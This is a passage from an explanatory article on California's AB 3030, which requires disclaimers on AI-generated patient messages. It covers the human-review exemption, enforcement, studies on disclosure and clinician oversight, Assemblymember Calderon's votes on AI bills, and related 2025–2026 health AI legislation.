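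The human review exemption, which the Senate added in June 2024, lets providers omit both the disclaimer and the contact instructions from messages they have read and reviewed. The reviewer needs a licence or certificate in a health profession, so a nurse or pharmacist can review messages but a receptionist cannot.

AB 3030 requires a way for patients to reach a human, but human review of AI-generated messages is optional. A clinic can send any number of unreviewed messages if it labels them. Some summaries make the law sound stricter. Wang's *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities*, a short commentary from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes a "second requirement" to keep humans involved. Wang also notes that the law may indirectly affect software developers, presumably because clinics will want products that add the notices for them.

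### Three messages from one clinic

Suppose a patient opens a blood test result in a clinic's portal, and a generative AI chatbot explains that the cholesterol level is high and what that could mean. If no clinician sees the answer, the clinic must keep a disclaimer on the screen for the whole chat and tell the patient how to reach a person. If the software emailed the same explanation, one disclaimer at the top would be enough.

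The patient then writes to ask whether to start medication. The AI drafts a reply, and a doctor reads and reviews it before sending. The reply needs no disclaimer, even if the doctor changes nothing. The UC San Diego pilot worked this way, although the hospital chose to keep its notice.

A week later the software reminds the patient of an appointment. Scheduling is administrative, so the reminder is exempt even if no one checked it. But if the clinic adds that the visit is to discuss high cholesterol, the message contains information about the patient's health and probably needs a disclaimer. A clinic that wants to avoid the question can limit its reminders to the date, time and place.

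### Enforcement

AB 3030 sets no fine of its own, but it lets the California Department of Public Health, which licenses hospitals and clinics, use its existing powers against those that break the law. For hospitals, these include fines of up to $25,000 for a violation that does not put patients in immediate danger. The Medical Board of California handles violations by doctors, except doctors of osteopathic medicine, whose violations go to the Osteopathic Medical Board.

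AB 3030 also carries no criminal penalties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes certain violations of the rules for health facilities and clinics as misdemeanours punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to 180 days in jail, or both. Those penalties come from other articles of the code, which AB 3030 does not cite.

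Violations of AB 3030 are hard to spot because a patient who receives a message without a disclaimer cannot tell whether a doctor wrote or reviewed it or the clinic broke the law. The law does not require clinics to record who reviewed each message, although such records would make an inspector's job easier, and it does not require providers or regulators to publish compliance figures. Enforcement therefore probably depends on complaints from staff, or on a harmful message that leads someone to investigate.

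### Do disclosure and review work?

Calderon argued that telling patients about AI would maintain their trust. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. They asked more than 1,400 members of a patient advisory group at Duke Health in North Carolina to rate replies to hypothetical messages, on matters from a prescription refill to a possible cancer on a scan. The patients preferred AI-drafted replies by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but were about 0.1 points less satisfied when a reply disclosed the use of AI than when it named a human author.

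Telling patients about AI use seems to do a clinic very little harm, which weakens the objection that notices will upset them. But the survey provides no evidence that notices make patients more trusting. It also did not test whether notices help patients catch mistakes, which may be the most useful effect of a notice.

The exemption depends on a different assumption, that a clinician who reads a draft will notice its errors. The Assembly Health Committee's analysis of the same later bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), gives reasons to doubt this. Committee consultant Logan Hess describes a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease from X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without help, 76–78% of the time with a good AI model, and 62% of the time with a systematically biased one. Showing them how the AI had reached its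 answer did not solve the problem.

Reading an X-ray is different from checking an email, but Hess also cites a study of AI-drafted messages to cancer patients. It suggested that doctors might adopt the software's medical assessment when they meant only to borrow its wording, and might find this hard to notice. Doctors do catch errors, as one did with the unnecessary X-ray in the UC San Diego pilot. But a doctor may miss an error in a convincing draft, and under AB 3030 the patient then gets no warning either.

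### Calderon's votes on AI bills

Three days before the final vote on AB 3030, Calderon voted for SB 1047, a much more ambitious AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems, to plan for catastrophic harms, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. The California Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records that the bill passed on August 28, 2024, by 48 votes to 16.

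Seven Democrats voted against SB 1047 and two Republicans voted for it, so Calderon was not simply following a party line. The bill passed with seven more votes than it needed, so her vote did not decide the outcome. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, the day after he signed AB 3030.

Newsom then set up an expert group to propose rules for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* (2025) describes it as a more limited version of the vetoed bill. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish transparency reports and send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects employees who report problems. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists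 Calderon among the 59 members who voted for the bill on September 12, 2025. Seven voted against it and 14 did not vote.

Both bills impose duties on the companies that build AI, whereas AB 3030 imposes them on the clinics that use it. Calderon has therefore supported regulation that goes well beyond notices to patients, though her floor votes do not show her reasons.

Her other votes are less informative because nobody voted against the bills. In 2024 she joined a 73–0 vote for SB 942, which requires large generative AI companies to help people identify images, video and audio made with their systems. In 2025 the Assembly approved SB 11, on AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, by 79 votes to 0. The California Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) lists her among the 79.

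Calderon's work as chair of the Insurance Committee has also involved automated systems, including the wildfire models discussed at its oversight hearings. Her failed AB 75 dealt with aerial photographs of homes, which some insurers use AI to check for worn roofs or overhanging trees. Neither matter involved generative AI, but AB 75 resembled AB 3030 in that it would have required insurers to tell people about a technology they might not otherwise know was in use.

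### Health AI bills by other legislators

AB 489 of 2025, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, bars AI systems from posing as licensed health professionals. State licensing boards can act against companies that develop or deploy such systems. AB 489 therefore covers businesses that AB 3030 does not. A company that sells a medical chatbot to the public need not give patients Calderon's disclaimer, but it cannot present the chatbot as a doctor.

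In 2026 Assemblymember Liz Ortega proposed a much broader disclosure duty than AB 3030's. Her AB 2575 concerned clinical decision support systems, such as software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment or predicts which patients will get worse. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) shows that the bill would have added a new section directly after AB 3030's. The bill would have required providers to explain each tool's purpose, inputs, training data, known biases and limits to the staff who used it and the patients it might affect.

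Under the bill, patients would have learned when AI influenced a doctor's decision, even if the doctor wrote every word of the message. AB 3030 does not cover such uses, for instance a program that flags a suspicious scan. The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored the bill. The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which had both ended up neutral on AB 3030, opposed it as part of a coalition. They argued that it would burden tools that had worked well for years, including basic medication alerts, and leave clinicians less time for patients.

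Ortega agreed in April to drop the disclosures to patients. By late August the bill no longer changed the Health and Safety Code, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). Its remaining provisions were protection for health workers who override an AI recommendation and limits on a legal defence for developers and hospitals. Under the April text, developers and hospitals could not have escaped liability by arguing that a health worker's failure to override the AI broke the link between the AI and the harm.

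Both houses passed AB 2575, and in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United urged Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). The same day, he signed a group of AI bills that gave unions most of what they wanted, Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

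The bills he signed included Bonta's AB 1979, which the nurses had also sponsored. The April version would have barred providers from using AI to replace a clinician's professional judgment, including when educating patients about their health. That might have outlawed the cholesterol chatbot even with a disclaimer. The Medical Association objected that the bill would effectively ban AI from patient education and clinical records, even under a doctor's supervision.

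The final text of AB 1979 is narrower (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). Providers must take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to perform on its own any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. AB 1979 also requires companies that offer health chatbots to consumers to follow the state's medical privacy law.

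AB 1979 takes its definitions of AI, generative AI, a physician's office and a group practice from AB 3030, partly for convenience. AB 2885, another 2024 law, defined AI in the same words as Calderon's bill. GovBuddy's summary wrongly attributes the disclaimer rule to AB 1979. That rule comes from AB 3030, which the new law leaves unchanged.

In arguing for AB 1979, the nurses also indirectly criticized AB 3030's exemption. They rejected "the false promise of a human-in-the-loop model", in which AI does the clinical thinking and a clinician signs off on the result. AB 3030 lets a provider omit the disclaimer in that situation. The final version of AB 1979 does not remove the exemption, but it requires providers to leave clinicians free to disagree with the software.

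Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* describes two other 2026 laws that address some of the same concerns as AB 3030. SB 503 requires developers and providers to look for bias in clinical decision support systems and take reasonable steps to reduce it, which AB 3030's disclaimer cannot do. The other law requires large businesses to give customers access to a human agent, with exceptions for some hospital communications. AB 3030 already required something similar for unreviewed medical messages.

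All three laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and AB 1979 could then change what the clinic's chatbot may do. The chatbot can still tell a patient that a new result has arrived or help the patient find it, because AB 1979 exempts automated communication that involves no professional judgment. It can probably also give the normal range for cholesterol. But if it tells the patient what is wrong or which drug to take, it may be doing work that requires a licence. AB 3030 allows a clinic to send that advice with a disclaimer, but the disclaimer would not make it legal under AB 1979.
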